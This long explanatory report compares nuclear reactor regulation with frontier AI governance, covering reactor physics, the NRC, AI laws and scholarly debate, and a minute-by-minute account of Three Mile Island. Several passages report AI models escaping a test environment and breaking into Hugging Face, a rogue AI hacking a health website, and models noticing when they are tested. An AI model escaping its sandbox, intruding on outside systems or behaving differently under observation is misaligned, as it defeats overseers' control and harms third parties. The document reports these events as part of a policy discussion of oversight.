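# Lessons from nuclear safety for governing advanced AI

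## How are nuclear reactors and advanced AI made and regulated?

Nuclear power plants generate electricity by splitting atomic nuclei. The first to supply a public grid was a small reactor at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, in 1954, and about 440 reactors now produce roughly nine per cent of the world's electricity. Serious accidents have been few, but a single one can contaminate a region for decades. Nuclear power is therefore a high-hazard technology, meaning that its worst accident is so harmful that society cannot let it happen in order to learn how to prevent it. Governments had to write rules and train inspectors before they had all the evidence, and seventy years of records show how well they did.

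Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Some of the people who build these models think they belong in the same class of hazard as nuclear reactors, but this is disputed. Which lessons carry over from one field to the other depends on how each technology works and who has the authority to block it.

### How a reactor works and how it fails

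A nuclear power reactor boils water to make steam that drives a turbine. Its fuel is ceramic pellets of uranium dioxide, each about the size of a fingertip, stacked in long zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it splits and releases heat and two or three more neutrons. The chain reaction runs at a steady power if, on average, exactly one of those neutrons splits another nucleus. In most reactors, water flowing past the tubes slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split other nuclei, and carries away the heat used to make steam. To shut the reactor down, operators or an automatic system insert control rods, which absorb neutrons and nearly stop the chain reaction within seconds.

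The heat does not. The fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and go on decaying whatever the operators do. A standard approximation gives this decay heat, P, as a share of the reactor's power before shutdown, P₀:

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. A large reactor might produce 3,000 megawatts of heat, about a third of which becomes electricity. If it has run for a year, the formula gives about 190 megawatts one second after shutdown, 32 after an hour, 14 after a day, and between 7 and 8 after a week. Fourteen megawatts boils away five or six kilograms of water every second. A reactor therefore still needs cooling for days after shutdown, and much of nuclear safety engineering follows from that need.

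If cooling fails, the water boils away and uncovers the fuel. At around 1,200 °C, the cladding reacts rapidly with steam, which adds heat and produces hydrogen, an explosive gas. Near 2,800 °C, the fuel pellets melt. Engineers call this overheating and melting "core damage", and it is the step before a large release of radiation.

Core damage need not end in a radioactive release, because reactor designers rely on defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure causes a disaster. The innermost layer is the ceramic pellet, which traps most of the radioactive fragments. Cladding surrounds the pellet. The next layers are a steel vessel with walls about twenty centimetres thick and the containment, an airtight building of steel and reinforced concrete. The last layer is an emergency plan, with sirens, iodine tablets and evacuation routes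 for people nearby. This protection depends heavily on the layers being independent. If four layers each fail once in every hundred times they are needed, for unrelated reasons, all four will fail together once in a hundred million times. That figure does not apply if a single flood or bad decision can disable them all.

Three accidents dominate the history of nuclear power. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of a reactor core melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments, but the containment kept in almost all of the radiation. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, a power surge during a test blew apart a reactor that had no full containment, and fallout spread across Europe. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup power supply, and heat from radioactive decay melted the cores of three reactors that had shut down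 as designed.

### What a nuclear regulator does

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed and inspected civil reactors since 1975, when it took over the job from an agency that had also promoted the industry. Before construction begins, a manufacturer can submit a reactor design to the NRC for certification. An electricity company then applies for a licence to build and run that design at a named site, and must show that the plant could withstand a long list of equipment failures, earthquakes and floods. NRC engineers question the application and check the important calculations. Inspectors follow the construction, and the company may not load fuel until the agency has confirmed that the plant meets the terms of its licence. Licensing and construction can take more than a decade. The NRC first certified the design of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle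 plant in Georgia in 2006 and licensed them in 2012, and the first entered commercial service in 2023.

The NRC supervises a plant even after it closes, until its owner has dismantled it. The agency examines and licenses each control-room operator, and it stations resident inspectors at the plants who can go anywhere on the site. A plant that declares an emergency must notify the agency within an hour. The owner needs the agency's consent for significant changes to the plant, and the first operating licence expires after forty years. The NRC can also order a shutdown, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on shift. In May 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the agency to rewrite much of its rulebook and decide faster, but federal law still forbids anyone to run a power reactor without a licence.

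Other countries divide the work differently. British regulators, for instance, put more weight on the safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator makes this argument and the regulator challenges it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a narrower role than its reputation suggests, because it does not license reactors and cannot close them. It opened in July 1957, after 81 nations had approved its statute. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore research school, describes its work in sharing information about reactors and training people in nuclear safety. The agency also writes safety standards and sends expert teams to plants when governments invite them. Treaties give its inspectors rights of access, but they use these to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material into weapons.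 An "IAEA for AI" that acted as a safety regulator would therefore have powers over AI that the IAEA does not have over nuclear power.

### How companies train, test and release frontier AI

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. During pretraining, the first stage, tens of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the network predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right fragment slightly more probable. The model's abilities come from this training rather than from code written line by line. Developers discover many of those abilities only afterwards, whereas reactor designers can calculate most of a reactor's behaviour before it is built.

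In the second stage, post-training, the company turns this raw predictor into a usable product. It trains the model on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and on tasks with results that can be checked, such as writing a computer program that has to run. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Companies test a model throughout its development. Staff and outside specialists test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and "red teams" write prompts to try to get past its safeguards. The company then adds filters and monitoring, usually publishes a safety report, and releases the model. It can still change the model or switch it off if customers reach it through an app or a paid connection, but it cannot take back weights it has published for anyone to download.

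A company's own executives decide whether to release a model. Leading developers have written policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that set out which test results call for which safeguards, but each company applies its own policy and can amend it. The policies do sometimes constrain companies. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model in the autumn of 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. No American regulator could have refused permission for the launch.

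Release is also rather late for a decision of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The danger arose during testing, before any decision to launch. The NRC makes its last check before fuel goes into the reactor, and so before the first chain reaction. A comparable check on AI would have to come before or during training.

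### Which rules bind AI developers in late 2026

The European Union has the broadest law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in phases. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also act on risks from cyberattack, manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and, according to 高, have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach three per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

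These powers are real, but few people are available to enforce them. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The NRC had around 2,800 staff in the mid-2020s for fewer than a hundred power reactors and the country's other users of nuclear material, though the comparison is rough because the EU unit is only one part of the AI Office. The Commission also had no equivalent of the NRC's one-hour telephone notification when the Hugging Face intrusion happened. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post.

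In the United States, the binding rules on frontier models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within fifteen days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

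China comes closer to that. Measures in force since August 2023 require a company to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of swaying opinion. Much of the assessment concerns what the model will write, including about politics. The measures do not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in-house.

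Rules for AI are also vaguer than rules for reactors because regulators have less science to base them on. In 1974, American regulators capped the temperature of fuel cladding during a loss-of-coolant accident at 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). They could set a specific limit because chemists had measured how zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, behaves in steam. Nobody has a comparable figure for a neural network. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) advises governments to begin with broad principles, closely monitor how developers apply them, and turn them into specific rules as knowledge grows. It assumes that regulators have limited expertise and that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Under those assumptions, the advice is sound only if governments hire people to do the monitoring, which the paper also urges them to do quickly.

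Several powers held by nuclear regulators have no AI counterpart in the EU, the United States or China. No regulator licenses the training of frontier models, posts resident inspectors inside AI companies or examines the people who supervise training runs. No rule in force provides for stopping a training run partway through, and no law requires developers to plan and rehearse with public authorities for an emergency in which every other safeguard has failed. Two other powers have partial counterparts. Chinese registration resembles an operating licence but covers only public services. The EU's power to remove a model from its market resembles a shutdown order, but the model can still run everywhere else, including inside the company that built it.

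### Who wants AI governed like nuclear power

The best-known request for a licensing agency came from inside the industry. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence from a commission, and Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing records Altman agreeing that AI tools should need a licence too. Altman later asked for an agency to license all work on models beyond a set level of capability, with the power to revoke licences; tests of dangerous abilities that a model must pass before release; and audits by independent experts. He wanted this scheme for future systems and said that the models available then did not need it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted developers to make a safety case to outside reviewers, as in drug approval. Christina Montgomery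 of IBM disagreed with both, arguing that existing agencies should regulate particular uses of AI and that building a new one would only delay action on present risks.

Within a week, according to the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI was also calling for an international authority to inspect and audit the most capable systems. Soon afterwards, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed an AI watchdog modelled on the IAEA. The industry's tone had changed by May 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate and, according to Fortune (2025), said he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

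David Robinson revived the nuclear comparison in October 2026 in an article in *The Atlantic* explaining his resignation from OpenAI, where he had led transparency work on the safety team. He had overseen the safety reports for twelve model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. OpenAI, he wrote, "has thrived by trial and error". Altman had defended a similar approach in 2023, when he told senators that the way to make AI safe was to release it "while these systems are still relatively weak and deeply imperfect" and learn from what happened. That policy makes sense as long as failures do little harm. Robinson argues that this is no longer the case, with agents escaping from tests and models getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

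*Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants* (Chen, 2026), an article on the technology site Engadget, presents a former employee's remarks as a call for regulation. But the words it quotes, "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", describe how a laboratory should run itself. A company could adopt that discipline immediately without a regulator, whereas creating the agency that Altman once requested would take an act of Congress. Constantin reports that OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. At about the same time, after a meeting at the White House, leading AI executives committed to internal controls and outside analysts instead of government rules. President Trump opposes regulating AI and calls the warnings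 about its dangers a "hoax".

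## How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

When Senator Graham compared AI with nuclear power in 2023, he meant power plants and the commission that licenses them, but much of the argument since then has been about nuclear weapons. States build nuclear weapons to threaten destruction, and they limit them, if at all, by bargaining with rivals. Companies build reactors to sell electricity, nobody wants a disaster, and a government can impose safety rules within its own borders. An objection that defeats the weapons comparison may therefore do little to weaken the reactor comparison, though critics seldom separate the two.

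Even the reactor comparison has to be judged one lesson at a time, because each lesson from nuclear safety depends on particular features of reactors and applies to AI only if AI shares them. For example, resident inspectors are useful partly because a reactor stays in one place.

### What AI and reactors have in common

Most people harmed by a nuclear accident had no part in running the plant. Rain carried Chernobyl's fallout onto Welsh hillsides, and British authorities restricted the sale of sheep from some of them for 26 years. A company that pays only part of the cost of a disaster tends to spend too little on preventing one. That is the basic reason for having someone else set the standard. AI developers impose risks on outsiders too. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, cites a rogue AI that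 hacked an Australian government health website. This similarity supports outside oversight and some form of liability, though liability may be harder to apply to AI. Investigators can trace fallout to a reactor, but harm from AI may involve a developer, a customer and a stranger who altered a published model.

Nuclear regulators also deal with few operators, so inspectors can get to know each plant. Close supervision of frontier AI training would be affordable too, because only a handful of companies do it. Bhardwaj calls the largest firms hostages of one another, since a reckless launch by one puts pressure on the others to follow. That gives them a reason to agree on common standards. The numbers grow further from the frontier. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. The case for resident inspectors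 is good where the most capable models are trained, but weaker for less capable ones.

In both fields, officials depend on experts who may have a stake in the outcome. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, describes the historian Benjamin Wilson's account of Cold War scientists who advised the government, campaigned publicly for arms control and worked privately for weapons-makers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' record of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, describes policymakers who often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules. Companies can fill that gap. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators think OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

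All this supports the nuclear practice of giving a regulator its own engineers. But American national laboratories and the navy ran reactors before electricity companies did, so the government had specialists to draw on from the start. In AI, most specialists and the most capable models are in private companies.

The nuclear and AI industries are less alike in commercial rivalry than they first appear. American reactor manufacturers competed for orders in the 1960s, but most of the electricity companies that ran the plants had regional monopolies and lost nothing by telling each other about a faulty valve. An AI company that shares a safety technique or delays a launch may lose customers within weeks. AI companies would therefore need more help from the law to adopt the nuclear industry's habit of sharing safety information.

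Rivalry between nations is closer to the nuclear case. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal of 1953 led to the IAEA, but Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that it was also an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the postwar order. Other governments are now similarly suspicious of American motives in AI. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments towards a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A safety proposal from the leading country can look like, and sometimes is, a way of staying ahead.

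Nuclear engineers have only three famous accidents to learn from, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on that scale. Both fields must therefore learn from near misses, which are events that caused little or no harm but could have led to a serious accident. AI developers can also run a model thousands of times in a test and record what it does, whereas nuclear engineers can't deliberately melt the core of a full-size power reactor to study the effects. The AI tests are less informative if the model behaves differently outside them.

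### Where they differ

Engineers can predict a reactor's behaviour far better than a model's. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, and warns that opaque models can fail in ways nobody thought to look for. Lessons that rest on measured limits and calculated safety margins therefore do not apply to AI, at least for now, but lessons about procedure still do, such as independent review and the authority to stop work. Nuclear regulators also acted on incomplete knowledge. They had licensed dozens of American reactors before they settled the 1974 limit on cladding temperature. That limit followed long hearings in which the government's own specialists disputed how well emergency cooling would work.

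Software is also easy to copy. A damaged reactor stays where it is, but a thief can steal a model's weights, and anyone can keep weights that a company has published. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. A shutdown order achieves little once other people have the weights, so protection has to come earlier, through security around training and the decision whether to publish.

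Copying spreads faults as well. France had a mild version of this problem in 2022, when its electricity company took a dozen reactors of related designs offline to look for or repair cracked pipes. A flaw in a popular AI model would reach every customer at once, but its developer could correct all the copies it hosts within hours, whereas repairing a fleet of reactors takes months or years.

A power reactor makes electricity, and its regulators know fairly well what they are trying to prevent. One AI model may write software, answer medical questions and plan a chemistry experiment. No single agency could judge all those uses, which supports Christina Montgomery's argument for leaving them to existing regulators. Her argument is weaker against supervising the developer itself, because stolen weights or a model that escapes from a test are much the same problem whatever customers use the model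 for.

Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear technology. This contrast is sharp for weapons but less so for reactors, which American electricity companies have run since the late 1950s. For reactors, the order of events matters more. From 1946 the US government owned all the country's fissionable material, and when Congress let companies into the business in 1954, it could require them to get a licence first. A licensing law for AI would take away companies' existing freedom to operate without one. They have a lot of money at stake. The Federation of American Scientists puts current spending on AI data centres at more than $400 billion, against less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

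AI companies also replace their best models within months, so a model would be obsolete long before it finished a licensing process as slow as Vogtle's. An AI regulator could still adapt the NRC's rule on significant changes to a licensed plant. It would approve a company's procedures once and then examine each major change to the company's models.

The hardest difference to address is that a capable model may act against the people overseeing it. David Robinson warned that models are getting better at noticing tests, whereas a pressure gauge reads the same whether or not an inspector is watching. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a model that does well on a test will behave the same way outside it. Nuclear operators have experience with a similar problem, because their staff can deceive them. The NRC requires plants to guard against a saboteur with inside access, and it stages mock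 attacks on each site at least once every three years. Those security methods suit AI better than failure rates for pumps and valves do, although a human saboteur cannot copy himself or work as fast as a model.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

The fullest survey of this literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), by a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. It reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint archive and the web for work in English, and followed up the reference lists. She included studies that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear technology, history or strategy. She excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing agreements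 to particular uses of AI. These criteria suit a review of lessons, but they favour authors who had already decided that nuclear history was worth studying, so the number of studies is evidence of interest in the comparison, not of its soundness.

Hatz sorts the studies into four problem areas: the first attempts by scientists and governments to control atomic energy in the 1940s, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and safety regulation within a country. The last group is the most closely related to reactors. Hatz cites only seven studies in it and describes it as "quite optimistic".

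Her explanation is that these authors can adapt existing frameworks from nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. They recommend that developers show their risks to be below limits set in advance and report incidents, and that an outside body with a clear mandate monitor them during development, testing and use. National rules also seem more workable than an AI treaty, which would require countries to verify one another's software and trust one another's motives. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, according to one interpretation that Hatz reports, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. A national regulator with legal powers can send its own inspectors without asking a rival country's permission. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, likewise argue that governing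 AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. But even if national rules could work, a government may decline to adopt them, as the US government has so far.

Hatz mainly argues that an analogy can help even where the cases differ. It can supply concepts. She describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of arms races and patent races, in which spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The analogy can also supply warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and he concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that a secret lead will give them time for it later. Finally, the history of bold proposals, such as international ownership of dangerous nuclear facilities, can make people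 take equally bold ideas about AI seriously.

She is right that none of these uses requires AI to be much like a bomb, but some are better guides to policy than others. Ord's warning depends only on secrets leaking in both fields, and anyone can check whether AI companies' secrets do. Diplomats once discussed international ownership, which is a reason to consider the idea for AI but not evidence that it would work, especially since the original plan failed. Someone who wants to copy a nuclear institution, as Altman did in 2023, has to show a much closer similarity between the two fields.

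### The case against the comparison

The security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear framework altogether in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the effort to stop nuclear weapons spreading as an export cartel, in which countries that control enriched uranium and plutonium supply nuclear materials for power stations but refuse them to governments that want a bomb. Such a cartel needs an input that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has none. The closest equivalent is the advanced chip. The American company NVIDIA dominates design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. But smugglers have taken chips into China, Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms can get more out of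 the same hardware. In their view, export controls therefore delay the spread of the technology but cannot prevent it. If free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, then controlling the leading companies achieves even less.

Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, so a framework designed around weapons neglects most of what matters about it. They add that AI's strategic value rises incrementally, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. They accept that superintelligence might change this, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. They would rather build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which manage widely available technologies.

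Most of this argument is about nuclear weapons rather than reactors. The NRC's power over a reactor depends on the plant being large, fixed and illegal to run without a licence, not on uranium being scarce. The data centres that train frontier models are also large and fixed. Licensing can also work for a hazard that grows by degrees, since the NRC already regulates small research reactors more lightly than power plants. Horowitz and Kahn's description of AI as "not a weapon at all" is equally true of a power reactor. One of the regulators they prefer as a model, the Food and Drug Administration, is itself a strict licensing agency that must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Two of their points do weaken the reactor comparison. AI has too many uses for one regulator to oversee, and no licence can control a model that anyone can download.

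Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is more selective. She argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over rival comparisons and is misdirecting American policy. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks that three parts of the comparison need closer study: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme would leave little of either. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable also distrusted the Manhattan Project as a model, because most frontier AI development takes place outside government.

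Gibbons finds the comparison partly useful for command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's authority to launch first, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. But a nuclear weapon kills directly, while a released model causes harm later, when people use it to attack computer networks, manipulate markets or develop biological weapons.

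Her point about lone decision-makers strengthens the case for regulating AI like nuclear reactors, because licensing prevents a single company from making such decisions alone. Her point about harm after release weakens that case, because customers can misuse a model in ways its developer never intended, whereas they cannot cause a meltdown by using a nuclear plant's electricity. Reactor-style supervision is therefore better suited to preventing theft, escape and accidents inside the company than misuse by the public. Drug regulation may be a better guide for dealing with public misuse, because it continues after a product goes on sale.

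In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He rates each technology on the traits he considers most relevant to governing it. His ratings for genetic engineering refer to the mid-1970s.

| Trait | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
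|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civil and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Encryption is a difficult precedent for licensing AI. The US government tried to stop the export of strong encryption software, but the knowledge spread anyway, and the constitutional protection of free speech made it doubtful that officials could restrict published code at all. Genetic engineering is a more encouraging precedent. In the 1970s biologists paused certain experiments until they had agreed on safety guidelines, and the pause worked because there were few researchers and they agreed on the risks. Vermeer doubts that a pause in AI research would succeed without similar agreement, and notes that even many signatories of a 2023 call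 for a pause ignored it. He says a serious incident could change this.

Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and reliant on hardware that governments can monitor, parts of the nuclear model may fit. If the risks are minimal, the internet's looser system of shared standards would be enough. If AI is dangerous but cheap, he recommends partnerships like those in genetic engineering and warns against the aggressive controls that failed for encryption. By late 2026, each description fits some part of AI. Training a frontier model resembles the nuclear case, many everyday products pose little danger, and a capable model with published weights may be cheap and dangerous. His nuclear chapter is about stopping the spread of weapons, so it doesn't test whether reactor licensing would work for AI.

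### The limits of arguing from one history

Nobody can rerun the last seventy years without nuclear regulators to see what difference they made. Hatz reports the same worry from Ord, who notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and from Zaidi and Dafoe, who point to the sample of one and possible biases in the historical record. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules, electricity companies began to inspect one another, and plants retrained their operators. American reactors became more reliable over the next two decades, but because these changes came together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Reactor history offers somewhat better evidence than weapons history, since about thirty countries run plants under different regulators, but many of them bought similar designs and borrowed one another's rules, so they are not independent experiments.

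Famous cases also mislead because people choose them for how they ended. An investigator who finds that managers ignored a warning before an accident will be inclined to blame the accident on that. Testing this explanation requires looking at plants where managers ignored similar warnings and nothing happened, but few historians study those plants. Comparing nearby plants can help. The Onagawa plant in Japan was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi was, but it shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground.

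The lesson also depends on which nuclear story is used. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from a security research centre at Stanford, argues that AI's dangers are less like nuclear war than like nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. Someone who starts from nuclear winter will think more about making food supplies and other systems resilient than about preventing one terrible decision. Popular versions of the history can also be wrong. Röhrlich notes that governments took more than a decade after Hiroshima to create the first international authority, and she considers it too simple to believe, as many people do, that the shock of the bombing persuaded them to control nuclear technology. She also argues that the technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated that line,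 and most later crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disagreements about where it lay.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, observes that the histories people cite when discussing the present tend to have reassuring endings, and he doubts that they would cite them so readily otherwise. The nuclear arms race is one of his examples. People who invoke it know that it did not end in nuclear war, but they cannot tell from that outcome alone how much of it was due to good policy and how much to luck.

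## Why do accidents happen in systems designed to be safe?

Investigators reconstructed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island almost second by second, which makes it an unusually clear example of how a well-protected plant can fail. A valve had failed in the same way at a similar plant eighteen months earlier, but little damage resulted. Comparing the two events helps separate what was bound to happen from what better management could have prevented.

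### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

The reactor had two loops of water. In the first, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boiled water in the second loop to make steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, with a cushion of steam at the top, kept the first loop at a pressure too high for boiling. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, so they inferred it from the level in the pressuriser.

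Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the reactor at 97 per cent of full power, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Water had probably leaked into the compressed-air system that operated some of the valves, as it had at least twice before. The turbine shut down within two seconds. Less heat was now leaving the first loop, so its pressure rose and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let out steam. After eight seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. So far the plant had responded as its designers intended.

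Three emergency pumps then started, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines. Workers had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier. A yellow maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights, and the operators missed the other.

The relief valve should have closed after thirteen seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the light going out meant only that the electrical command to open had ended. The company had added this light after the same valve failed open on 29 March 1978, which the NRC traced to a blown fuse.

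Two minutes into the accident, with pressure falling, two large pumps automatically began to inject about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The level in the pressuriser kept rising, at first because the coolant was heating up and expanding. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its steam cushion they would struggle to control the pressure. About four and a half minutes in, they switched off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. A minute later the coolant began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, so the gauge reading rose while the reactor was losing water.

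Eight minutes into the accident, an operator found the emergency valves closed and opened them. By then more than a hundred alarms had gone off. Several instruments showed signs of a leak. Water was collecting in the containment basement, and the pipe below the relief valve reached 285 °F (about 140 °C), well above the 200 °F that the plant's procedures listed as a sign of an open valve. But that pipe had already been running hot for some time because of a small leak, so the operators discounted the reading.

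Soon after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake, because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared the pumps would be damaged and had turned off all four by 5.41. With nothing forcing water through the core, the water around its top boiled away and the fuel cladding began to react with steam. At 6.22 someone closed a backup valve below the one that had stuck, but nobody restored the full flow of injected water for almost another hour. As much as two-thirds of the core was out of the water by 6.48. The releases of radiation were small, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable effects on anyone's health.

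### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 the relief valve at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had also stuck open. The NRC traced the failure to a missing relay in the valve's control circuit. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to another NRC report. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, recounts in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that his crew watched the level in the pressuriser rise and cut the injection of water, just as the crew at Three Mile Island would. After about twenty minutes he realised what was wrong, and the crew stopped the leak. They also had more time, because the reactor had been running at only about nine per cent of full power and was producing much less decay heat.

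Derivan blames the training. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, taught operators that pressure and pressuriser level fall together when a reactor loses coolant. This is true when a pipe full of water leaks, but when steam escapes from the top of the pressuriser, the pressure falls while the level rises. Nobody had analysed that case properly. The company's instructors put so much weight on not overfilling the pressuriser that an operator who overfilled it would fail the certification exam.

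Five weeks after the event, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelly wrote a memo that pointed out that the operators had stopped the injection without regard to pressure and suggested new guidelines. A colleague named Walters replied that the operators had acted correctly given their training, repeating the assumption that pressure and level move together, and no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

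Derivan made the same mistake as the Three Mile Island crew, so he has a reason to want them cleared. He speculates that the official investigators avoided blaming the manufacturer because of a coming lawsuit. But the memos support his main point, and it is hard to blame the mistake on individual carelessness when all five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse accepted the decision.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

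In 1979 the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the president's commission. He expected to write about power, his usual subject, but soon decided that the cause lay in how such organisations are built, as he recalls in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*. He developed the idea in a book, also called *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984. He used "normal accident" to mean one caused by small failures interacting in ways nobody foresaw. "Normal" describes a property of the system, not how often such accidents happen.

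Perrow's theory has two variables, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. On an assembly line, a broken machine visibly holds up the next one. At Three Mile Island, however, a leak at the top of one tank made the reactor look too full. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

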